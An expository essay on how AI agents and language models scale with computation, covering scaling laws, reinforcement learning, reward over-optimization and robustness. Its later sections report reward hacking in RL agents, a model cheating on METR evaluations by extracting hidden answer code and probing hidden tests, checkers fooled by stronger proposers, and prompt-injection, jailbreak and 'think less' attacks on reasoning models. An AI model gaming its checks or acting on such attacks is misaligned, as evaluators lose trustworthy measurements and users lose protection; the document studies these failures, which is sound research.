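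AlphaZero's search simulates board games correctly because it is given their rules. Its successor, MuZero, has to learn a model of its environment. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that more search helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go. Its Atari scores rose slightly and levelled off at around 100 simulations per decision, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for Atari. As with MC-AIXI-CTW, more search can't correct a wrong model, so to improve further, the agent has to use its computation to learn a better one.

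### What a larger language model gains

Pretraining spends almost all its computation on improving a model. A scaling law describes how the model's prediction error, or loss, falls as a result. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that simple power laws fit the loss well as models, datasets and training computation grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, defines a basic scaling law with a floor:

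L(C) = L∞ + a / C^α,

where C is computation (or model size, or data), L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks.

The exponent α is usually small. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, cuts its loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can predict an expensive model's performance from small ones.

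*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) discusses the popular explanation that the data itself follows power laws. If text contains a very large number of separate things to learn, a few common and most rare, a model improves quickly while it learns the common ones. Later computation goes into learning ever rarer things, each of which reduces the average loss by less.

How much a tenfold increase buys also depends on where it goes. A widely used formula, named after the language model Chinchilla, separates the effects of N parameters and D tokens (pieces of text) of training data:

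L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the amount of training data, D. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, of which 1.70 is a floor, 0.10 comes from having too few parameters and 0.20 comes from having too little data. If the last two terms shrink in proportion to N^(-0.3) and D^(-0.3), using ten times more computation to increase N and D by the same factor lowers the loss to 1.91. Using it all to increase N lowers the loss only to 1.95, and even an infinitely large model trained on the same data would reach only 1.90.

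Developers may run out of new text before they run out of computation. They can reuse old text, and *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) reports that going through the same data up to four times raises the loss by only about 0.5%. But Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, argue that the Chinchilla formula doesn't account for overfitting, in which a large model learns accidental details of its training examples. They add a term that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of distinct examples. Their formula implies that, on a fixed dataset, enlarging a model beyond a certain size makes it worse, even with unlimited computation. In their experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

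This limit depends partly on the training method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found that adding parameters eventually raised the loss under a standard method. With stronger regularization, which discourages overfitting, the loss instead fell as parameters were added, following a power law towards a limit that the data still determined.

### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling that can move

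In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that disappointed many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 followed that summer. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Epoch attributes this to more post-training, the stage after pretraining, which now includes a lot of reinforcement learning. Epoch adds that post-training is hard to scale because developers need many experiments to get it right.

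Reinforcement learning rewards a language model for correct answers, and no model can get more than 100% of them right. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

In the curve, R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its gain, and B sets the steepness. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). For the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

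Many of the tested design choices changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but only a few changed the ceiling itself. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. The table uses the 52% and 61% ceilings, but its other values are invented. Both recipes start at 30% with B = 1. The first reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours, and the second after 500.

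| GPU-hours | Slower recipe, 61% ceiling | Faster recipe, 52% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32.8% | 36.3% |
| 2,000 | 45.5% | 47.6% |
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 51.5% |
| 200,000 | 60.7% | 51.9% |

A developer who tested both recipes with 2,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one for a large run. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice, so they recommend estimating the whole curve. Even with the better recipe, the last tenfold increase in computation adds 2.5 percentage points, while switching from the faster recipe to the slower one at 20,000 GPU-hours adds almost seven points.

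Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that its model's success rate on training problems rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps, and that performance on new problems also improved smoothly. This can be consistent with the S-shaped curve, whose middle section is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes as approximations of the same process. Its fitted curves predicted later performance better for some training data and kinds of task than for others.

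Cheng and colleagues also argue that the training mostly changes how often a model uses each of its existing reasoning strategies. This can raise the success rate on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts. For example, if training changes a model's success rates on two problems from 50% and 1% to 90% and 0%, its average on one attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts, the model would almost certainly have solved both problems before training, and now it solves only the first.

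This was the most common pattern in their experiments, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. In a separate analysis, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 attempts by the original model. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model used 1% of the time would have an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

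### Thinking longer and trying more often

Language models can also use more computation while answering, by writing a longer chain of reasoning or making several attempts. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

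The way the system chooses an answer determines how far extra attempts can help. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among more and more attempts becomes increasingly certain to pick the wrong one. A reliable checker would find a correct answer within ten attempts 97% of the time. Voting can only bring out the answer that the model already favours, while a checker adds information. (Longer chains of reasoning sometimes lower accuracy too.)

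As in Hex, developers can trade training computation against test-time computation. Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes a talk in which the researcher Nicholas Roberts argued that reasoning models should be "overtrained", meaning trained on more data than would be best if only training computation mattered. A smaller model trained for longer uses less computation per attempt. Meta instead emphasizes delay, and says that several agents reasoning in parallel outperform one agent that thinks for longer, with a similar wait for the user.

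Progress has been faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from thinking longer, because it is by date rather than by computation, and reasoning models also receive more reinforcement learning.

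### When every new rule slows the next decision

Unlike MYCIN, Soar can turn extra computation into new rules. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed this cognitive architecture, a general design for an intelligent agent, in the early 1980s. When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, it searches for a solution and stores the result as a new rule, which it can apply immediately in similar situations.

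The difficulty is that Soar has to compare its rules with the current situation at every decision, including the many decisions where a given rule turns out to be irrelevant. Steven Minton, who studied a similar learning system in the 1980s, called this the utility problem. He measured a rule's worth as

utility = average saving × frequency of use − average cost of matching.

A rule that saves 100 milliseconds once in every 50 decisions saves 2 milliseconds per decision on average. If matching the rule takes 3 milliseconds at every decision, the system would be faster without it. A processor ten times as fast doesn't change this, because it divides both the time saved and the matching time by ten.

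Some rules take far more computation to match than others. If a rule has six conditions and each could apply to any of ten objects, the system may have to check 10⁶ combinations. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed in 1990 that a few such rules could slow Soar badly, and they proposed restricting the form of its rules to prevent this. Minton's system deleted rules whose utility was negative. In 1995, Robert Doorenbos described a matching algorithm that kept several systems fast even after they had learned 100,000 rules. The utility problem therefore limits simple designs, but it does not prove that rule-based architectures must stop improving.

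AlphaZero stores what it learns in a fixed number of weights, so evaluating a position takes as long after a million games as after one.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Storing everything in the same weights can also make a network worse at learning new tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks. In one experiment, each task was to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. With standard methods, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% on the 2,000th task, which is about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. Each test was on the task the network had just practised, so forgetting old tasks doesn't explain the drop.

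The same problem appeared in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot had to keep walking while the friction of the floor changed from time to time, and an agent trained with a standard algorithm adapted less and less well. As training continues, many of a network's units can stop responding to their inputs, its weights can grow, and the remaining units can come to duplicate one another. When this happens, more training computation further reduces the network's ability to adapt.

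Continual backprop, which Sutton and Javed hope to use in their own agents, prevented most of this by replacing a tiny fraction of the least useful units at each step. Penalizing large weights also helped. Both methods preserve some capacity in the network that further experience can change.

Reinforcement-learning networks have also become much larger. For years, researchers mostly used networks with only a few layers, because larger ones often brought no benefit. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman et al., 2024) reported that, with strong regularization, larger networks performed better across 40 simulated control tasks. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang et al., 2025) used networks of up to 1,024 layers and improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50 on tasks in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal. These results are strong evidence that deep reinforcement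 learning can use more computation. But the tasks did not keep changing, so the results don't establish that a large network can go on learning indefinitely.

### Agents that refine their first plan

An agent built on a language model can direct a whole research project, so it can also use computation to change its approach. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, studied how often agents do this when they post-train other language models. In each run, the agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to raise a small model's score on a benchmark. In the 1,338 runs they analysed, the agents usually completed the work and improved the model.

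The agents rarely changed strategy, which Lim and colleagues define as the choice of training algorithm, data source and training stages. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts, 74 (2.1%) differed in any of these. The initial choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started by adjusting all of the model's weights to imitate example answers, while Codex CLI usually adjusted only a small number of weights.

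Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Code a journal of its experiments, a library of technical advice and a second agent that evaluated its results. They tracked its score as it used more tokens. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the first half of the token budget added 51.8 points and the second half added 9.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the second half added 2.1 points for about 11 million tokens. On the much harder AIME 2025, even the best run solved just one more problem out of 30 after about 14 million additional tokens, a difference small enough to be chance.

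They explain this by splitting the gap between the agent's score V and the best achievable score V\* into two parts:

V\* − V = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V],

where V\*(s₁) is the best score that the agent's first strategy could reach. If the agent scores 63, its strategy could reach 65 and a different strategy could reach 80, then refining the current strategy can close only 2 points of the 17-point gap. On this diagnosis, the agents spent their extra tokens on the second bracket and left the first untouched.

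The agent's response to advice supports the diagnosis. It adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions for refining its current strategy and none of the 21 for changing it. In one case, it wrote a reinforcement learning program but never ran it. Lim and colleagues also copied runs at a midpoint and told the agent to switch to a specific alternative strategy. With the same remaining budget, the redirected runs beat the originals on all three benchmarks, by 17.44 points on GSM8K. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its strategy every time. A human review before training led the agent to start with a different strategy, but it then stuck to that one just as firmly.

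The evidence for switching is limited because it comes from one copied run per benchmark, and the researchers chose when to switch and what to switch to. All the controlled experiments used the same small model. The agent with more tokens also had better tools than the ordinary version, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tokens. Lim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models gave more erratic results or had been trained on the test questions. Those newer models may revise their strategies more or less often than Opus 4.6.

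### What the extra computation can change

Computation improves these systems when it can change something that determines their decisions. It changes the policy in AlphaZero and the model in pretraining, and it could change the strategy in a research project. MYCIN repeats a fixed procedure, so more computation would only make it faster.

Each of these changes has a limit that the next one can raise. MuZero's search in Atari levels off when its model is too inaccurate, and a more accurate model would let it improve further. Reinforcement learning levels off at a ceiling that a different recipe can raise. At present, people often make the last kind of change. Researchers at MiniMax, an AI company, introduced the more precise arithmetic that raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in tests by Khatri and colleagues. Lim and colleagues had to tell their agent which strategy to try.

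An architecture needs both the ability to change and a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Soar and the networks that lost their plasticity could change, but Soar's new rules could slow its later decisions, and the networks' earlier training made their later training less effective. AlphaZero can use the result of each game to tell which changes are good, and a language model in pretraining can use the next word of the text. Lim and colleagues' agents had benchmark scores, which they used to adjust their training settings but hardly ever to abandon a strategy.

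## What happens to a badly specified goal as computation grows?

In chess, an agent can use the result of each game as its reward, because its designers want it to win. Most tasks have no such score, so designers have to use a proxy reward, something they can measure in place of what they care about. A video site might reward its recommendation system for the time people spend watching, because it can't easily measure whether they are glad they watched. With more computation, the system gets better at increasing watch time, whether or not people are glad they watched.

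### The reward hypothesis

Majeed sets this problem aside by assuming the reward hypothesis, which states that some real-valued reward function exists that an agent can optimize to learn the behaviour people intuitively want. He also assumes that people can specify such a reward for any task of interest. He thinks this isn't hard, because people usually only need to recognize success. They can reward the agent when the cancer is cured, the chess game is won, or the dinner is ready and the kitchen clean, and leave the agent to work out how. If they can't tell two clean rooms apart, he sees no reason to give different rewards for the two ways of cleaning them.

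The second of these two assumptions is much stronger, because a suitable reward may exist without anybody being able to write it down. Majeed adds that the agent should ideally get no reward if it damaged something or cheated along the way, but a judge who sees only the finished room can't apply that rule. He acknowledges that a field of research starts from the possibility that the hypothesis is false.

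The assumption that the goal is well specified matters more as computation grows. Suppose a cleaning robot considers plans at random, and one plan in 10,000 is to hide the mess in a cupboard. That plan is quicker than actually cleaning, so it gets a slightly higher reward. A robot that considers 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while a robot that considers 100,000 is almost certain to. Both robots have the same flawed reward function, but only the one with more computation is likely to exploit the flaw.

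Removing every such flaw is hard. Apart from trivial cases, a proxy that no policy could exploit would have to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, according to a 2022 result summarized in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

### Picking the highest score

An imperfect proxy can still be useful. Suppose each option has a true value that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its measured score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution, and the agent picks the option with the highest score. With 10 options, the chosen one has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 options, these averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3.

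Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are zero, the expected true value of an option with score u is

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where V is the true value and X is the error. Here the variances are equal, so half of any high score is error. If the error had four times the variance of the true value, only a fifth of the score would be real.

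When the true value and the error have equal variance, searching a hundred times more options doubles both the true value of the chosen option and the amount by which its score overstates that value. The designer gets half the value the score indicates, but more computation still improves the result. Gao and colleagues point out that if all errors were like this, the true reward would always rise with the proxy.

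### When large errors are too common

The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. An option then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 10 through error alone, but only about a 2 in a billion chance of having a true value and an error that both exceed 5. If the errors were normal instead, a true value and an error both above 5 would be about ten billion times more likely than an error above 10.

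The highest score therefore tends to go to an ordinary option with a freak error. These are approximate true values for the winner.

| Options compared | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the agent does worse as it compares more options, and in the limit it does no better than choosing at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for independent errors whose tails are sufficiently heavier than those of the true value. They named the effect after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also proved that stronger selection raises the true value without limit if the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and the true value has no upper limit.

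Developers of language models often try to limit such errors with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail too. In the example above, scores over a million have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. A model that got such scores once in 100,000 answers would raise its average score by about 15 with a divergence of only 0.0003, though nearly all its answers would be no better or worse than before.

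This may not describe current systems. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. Most of the tests suggested light tails, but one was ambiguous.

But light-tailed errors are safe only if they are independent of the true value. In a variant that Kwa and colleagues describe, only mediocre options, those with true values between −1 and 1, have errors, which are normally distributed with a variance of 4. A score of 6 is hundreds of thousands of times more likely to come from a mediocre option than from an excellent one. The agent ends up with a mediocre option no matter how many it compares. Something similar happens if a reward model overrates long answers and good answers are usually short.

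### Measuring over-optimization

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can optimize a reward model before its answers get worse. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then optimized the proxy's score, either through reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and submitting the one that scored highest.

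The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When the model picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which in this case is log n − (n − 1)/n. α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400 and drops to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with n = 60,000.

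The effect of extra computation depended on whether Gao and colleagues used it to enlarge the reward model or the language model. A larger reward model had a smaller β, so the language model could optimize it further before the gold score fell. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to over-optimization. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. However, they compared only two language model sizes, and the gold scores came from a model rather than from people. They also warned that their laws may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

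Later studies found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and adds that evaluators that reason better are not necessarily harder to exploit.

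The evidence is mixed on whether bigger models over-optimize more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews it and cites one comparison in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion, so size alone doesn't predict how badly a model will exploit its reward.

Some proxies fail long before optimization becomes strong. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. On these examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The model's answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01, so keeping the model close to its starting point would not have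 prevented the damage.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

Gao and colleagues measured smooth declines, which a developer could anticipate. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that the true reward can also collapse suddenly. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID-19 policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and in some tests they varied the training time, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations. As the agents got stronger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly.

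In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while large networks stopped it permanently on the ramp.

Arithmetic shows why this scores higher on the proxy. Suppose ten cars travel at 30 metres per second and would have to slow to 27 to let an eleventh join. The average speed is 27 if the eleventh car merges and 300/11, or about 27.3, if it stays on the ramp. Because the two scores are so close, a small improvement in the agent can switch it from letting the car merge to keeping it on the ramp, where it never finishes its commute.

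The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the settings, including some where agents exploited the difference between them. A designer who checked the proxy against ordinary behaviour might well have approved it.

Four of the proxies caused no such decline as networks grew, so exploitation was not inevitable. In Riverraid, for instance, an agent rewarded for surviving with as few shots as possible also scored well in the real game, because it earned points by flying further. The count of five depends on which reward we treat as the true one. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but raised the expected cost of treatment. That is a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but many patients would prefer the safer one.

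When an agent does exploit a proxy reward, whether it counts as scalable depends on what the performance curve V(c) measures. The curve rises with computation if V is the proxy reward, but falls if V is what people want. An agent can therefore meet the definition of scalability even though its users would be better off running it with less computation.

### When cheating distorts the measurement

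Tests of an agent's ability are proxies too. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

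| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may hide tasks the model could have solved honestly. Excluding cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR believed the model was not significantly more capable than its best rivals.

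One evaluation can't establish that computation caused the cheating, and METR notes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. But anyone plotting ability against computation has to decide how to score cheating, and in this evaluation that choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

### Can the agent learn the goal?

One response is to use computation to improve the goal as well as the agent. In reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed as a research direction, the agent's reward comes from a model that learns from human feedback. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns a score r for each answer such that

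P(a person prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this kind of learning scaled: larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the agent changes and use them to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if the constants stayed the same in every round, k rounds of this would add βd log k to the final gold score under reinforcement learning, so going from two rounds to four would help only as much as going from one to two.

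Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. They proved, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They then tested how the peak gain depends on M, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, and a straight line explained 57.1%. (Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain.)

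Returns diminish quickly in either case. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), it would grow by only about 40% as M rose from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range tested.

Aouad and colleagues advise that K, the amount of optimization, should grow like log M, where M is the number of comparisons, since optimizing more than that risks exploiting the proxy. When an agent picks the best of n answers, K is about log n − 1, so n should grow at most roughly in proportion to M. An agent with a thousand times more computation could generate a thousand times more answers, but it would also need about a thousand times more comparisons to use them safely. If people have to make those comparisons, more computation doesn't provide them. A large model can make them instead, as in this experiment, but the agent then learns that model's preferences.

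More comparisons also don't help if people make the same mistake each time. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball. Further approval from people who were fooled would only have reinforced this behaviour. Recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, aims to reduce this kind of error.

Assistance games address a different weakness, the agent's certainty about its reward. A person and an assistant share a reward function, but the assistant doesn't know it and has to infer it from what the person does. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the person wants tea and a 40% chance that they want coffee. The right drink gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, so making tea immediately has an expected value of 0.2. If waiting to see which jar the person reaches for would reveal what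 they want but reduce the reward by 0.1, waiting has an expected value of 0.9. An assistant with a fixed reward for making tea would have no reason to wait.

Early assistance games had about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons in a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and builds on methods for solving large games, including AlphaZero's. An agent can therefore learn a goal using the same search and learning that make other agents scale.

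The assistant still needs a model of how people act on their goals, and that model may be wrong. Suppose it assumes people reach for the right jar 99% of the time, when they actually do so only 70% of the time. If it started out undecided, seeing someone reach for the coffee would make it 99% sure they wanted coffee, when it should be only 70% sure. It would then stop watching and start making coffee too early, and a faster processor would only make it reach that mistake sooner.

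## Does an agent stay reliable when its computation changes?

Majeed's robustness requirement covers only slight perturbations, so it doesn't establish whether an agent tested on one machine will behave as well on one that is a thousand times faster or slower. He calls the agents in his thesis "inherently robust" because the main results allow for a small error ε.

Results of this kind bound how much return an agent can lose from a small error. In Hutter's theorem on merging histories, if the action values of merged histories differ by at most δ, the agent loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 0.2 when δ is 0.001. When δ is 0.05, the theorem gives no guarantee, because the bound is 10, which is also the highest possible return.

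A large increase in computation can change an agent's policy, whereas a faulty sensor changes only what the agent observes. The cleaning robot was almost certain to find the plan that hid the mess when it considered 100,000 plans instead of 100, even with the same sensors and reward function. An agent's tolerance of small errors on one machine is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on a much faster one.

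### Stronger, weaker or unbalanced

*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) proposes that an AI design should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when its capabilities change. It distinguishes robustness to scaling up, scaling down and relative scale. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the same three properties in a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on.

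A design is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the agent being too weak to cause trouble. To check this, Garrabrant suggests imagining that the agent actually maximized whatever it optimizes. In one of his examples of failure, an agent's restrictions make the best way to do its task also produce a side effect its designers like. Suppose a warehouse robot has to find parcels without a map, so it walks down every aisle and reports any leaks it passes. A stronger robot might work out each parcel's position from the order records, stop walking the aisles and miss the leaks.

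Robustness to scaling down means that the design doesn't depend on the agent being powerful enough. A weaker agent may stop being useful, but Demski and Garrabrant want it to fail safely. Garrabrant's example is an agent that predicts what people would approve of and bases further predictions on those. Suppose a plan depends on ten such predictions, each independently right 99% of the time. All ten are then right about 90% of the time. If a slower machine reduces the accuracy of each prediction to 90%, all ten are right only about 35% of the time.

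Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) describes this property as whether a solution still works if the AI is not optimal or perfect. By that description, the property matters for every real agent, because a proof about an ideal agent such as AIXI may not hold for an approximation of it.

A design is robust to relative scale if it doesn't need its parts to be similarly powerful. Demski and Garrabrant mention generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes, such as images, and another tries to tell them from real ones. If the second network gets so good that it rejects every fake with certainty, the first no longer learns which fakes were better, and training can fail.

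### The proposer and the checker

Garrabrant illustrates relative scale with an agent in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If only the first part grows stronger, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Even a proposer that isn't trying to fool the checker can get a harmful plan accepted if it proposes enough plans. Suppose each plan has a 0.1% chance of being both harmful and accepted by a fixed checker, independently of the other plans. The chance that at least one gets through is 1% after 10 plans and 63% after 1,000. The formula for k plans, 1 − 0.999ᵏ, is the same as the toy theorem prover's, but here it gives the probability of failure.

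How fast the risk grows depends on the independence assumption. If the proposer keeps producing variations of one plan, the checker will tend to judge them alike, and the risk grows more slowly. If all the plans succeed or fail together, the risk stays at 0.1%. But a proposer that learns from each rejection what the checker overlooks can raise the risk per plan above 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that a single harmful plan is enough to cause a failure, which is true if the agent carries out every plan the checker accepts. If the checker accepts half of all plans and the agent carries out one of these at random, the risk is 0.2% however many plans the agent considers. But an agent normally picks the plan with the highest score. If harmful plans score well because they exploit a flaw in the scoring, the risk again rises with the number of plans.

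Suppose now that the checker improves too, so that each plan's chance of being harmful and accepted falls.

| Plans | Fixed checker | Chance per plan falls 10-fold for every 100 times more plans | Chance per plan falls 100-fold for every 100 times more plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1% |

A checker that improves more slowly than the proposer only delays the loss of reliability. The total risk of approving a bad plan stays constant only if the risk per plan falls as fast as the number of plans grows.

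Even if the same model proposes plans and checks them, it may get better at proposing plans faster than at finding flaws in them. In a comment on *Robustness to Scale*, one reader raised a similar worry about training both sides of an asymmetric game. Designers could measure the difference with the method from *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), which fits a curve to how the ratio of a model's error rates in two settings changes with training computation.

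### Does more thinking protect a model from attackers?

Researchers can test some of this directly in language models that reason before they answer, by running the same model with different amounts of test-time computation. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. An attacker put text there meant to make the model answer 42, for example, or add 1 to the correct answer.

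Longer attacks worked better, but the success rate of attacks of any fixed length tended towards zero as the model's computation grew. In some tasks the rate rose first, apparently because a model with very little computation couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either. More computation also stopped most attacks that hid instructions in a web page. Zaremba and colleagues had not trained the models to resist any of these attacks.

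The researchers also asked 40 people to try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of computation, without telling them which level they were attacking. The testers found 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Level of computation | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
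| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The extra computation roughly doubled the work of an attacker, which is a real gain but far from immunity.

More time to think helped little when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker could usually rephrase a request for advice on some misuse until an answer no longer clearly violated the policy. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may apply the law better with more time to think but can't fix a badly written law.

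Attackers can also make a model easier to trick by prompting it to reason only briefly, which Zaremba and colleagues call a "think less" attack. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and developers could watch for unusually short reasoning. Unusually long reasoning was also a warning sign, because at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model used the most computation than in typical cases.

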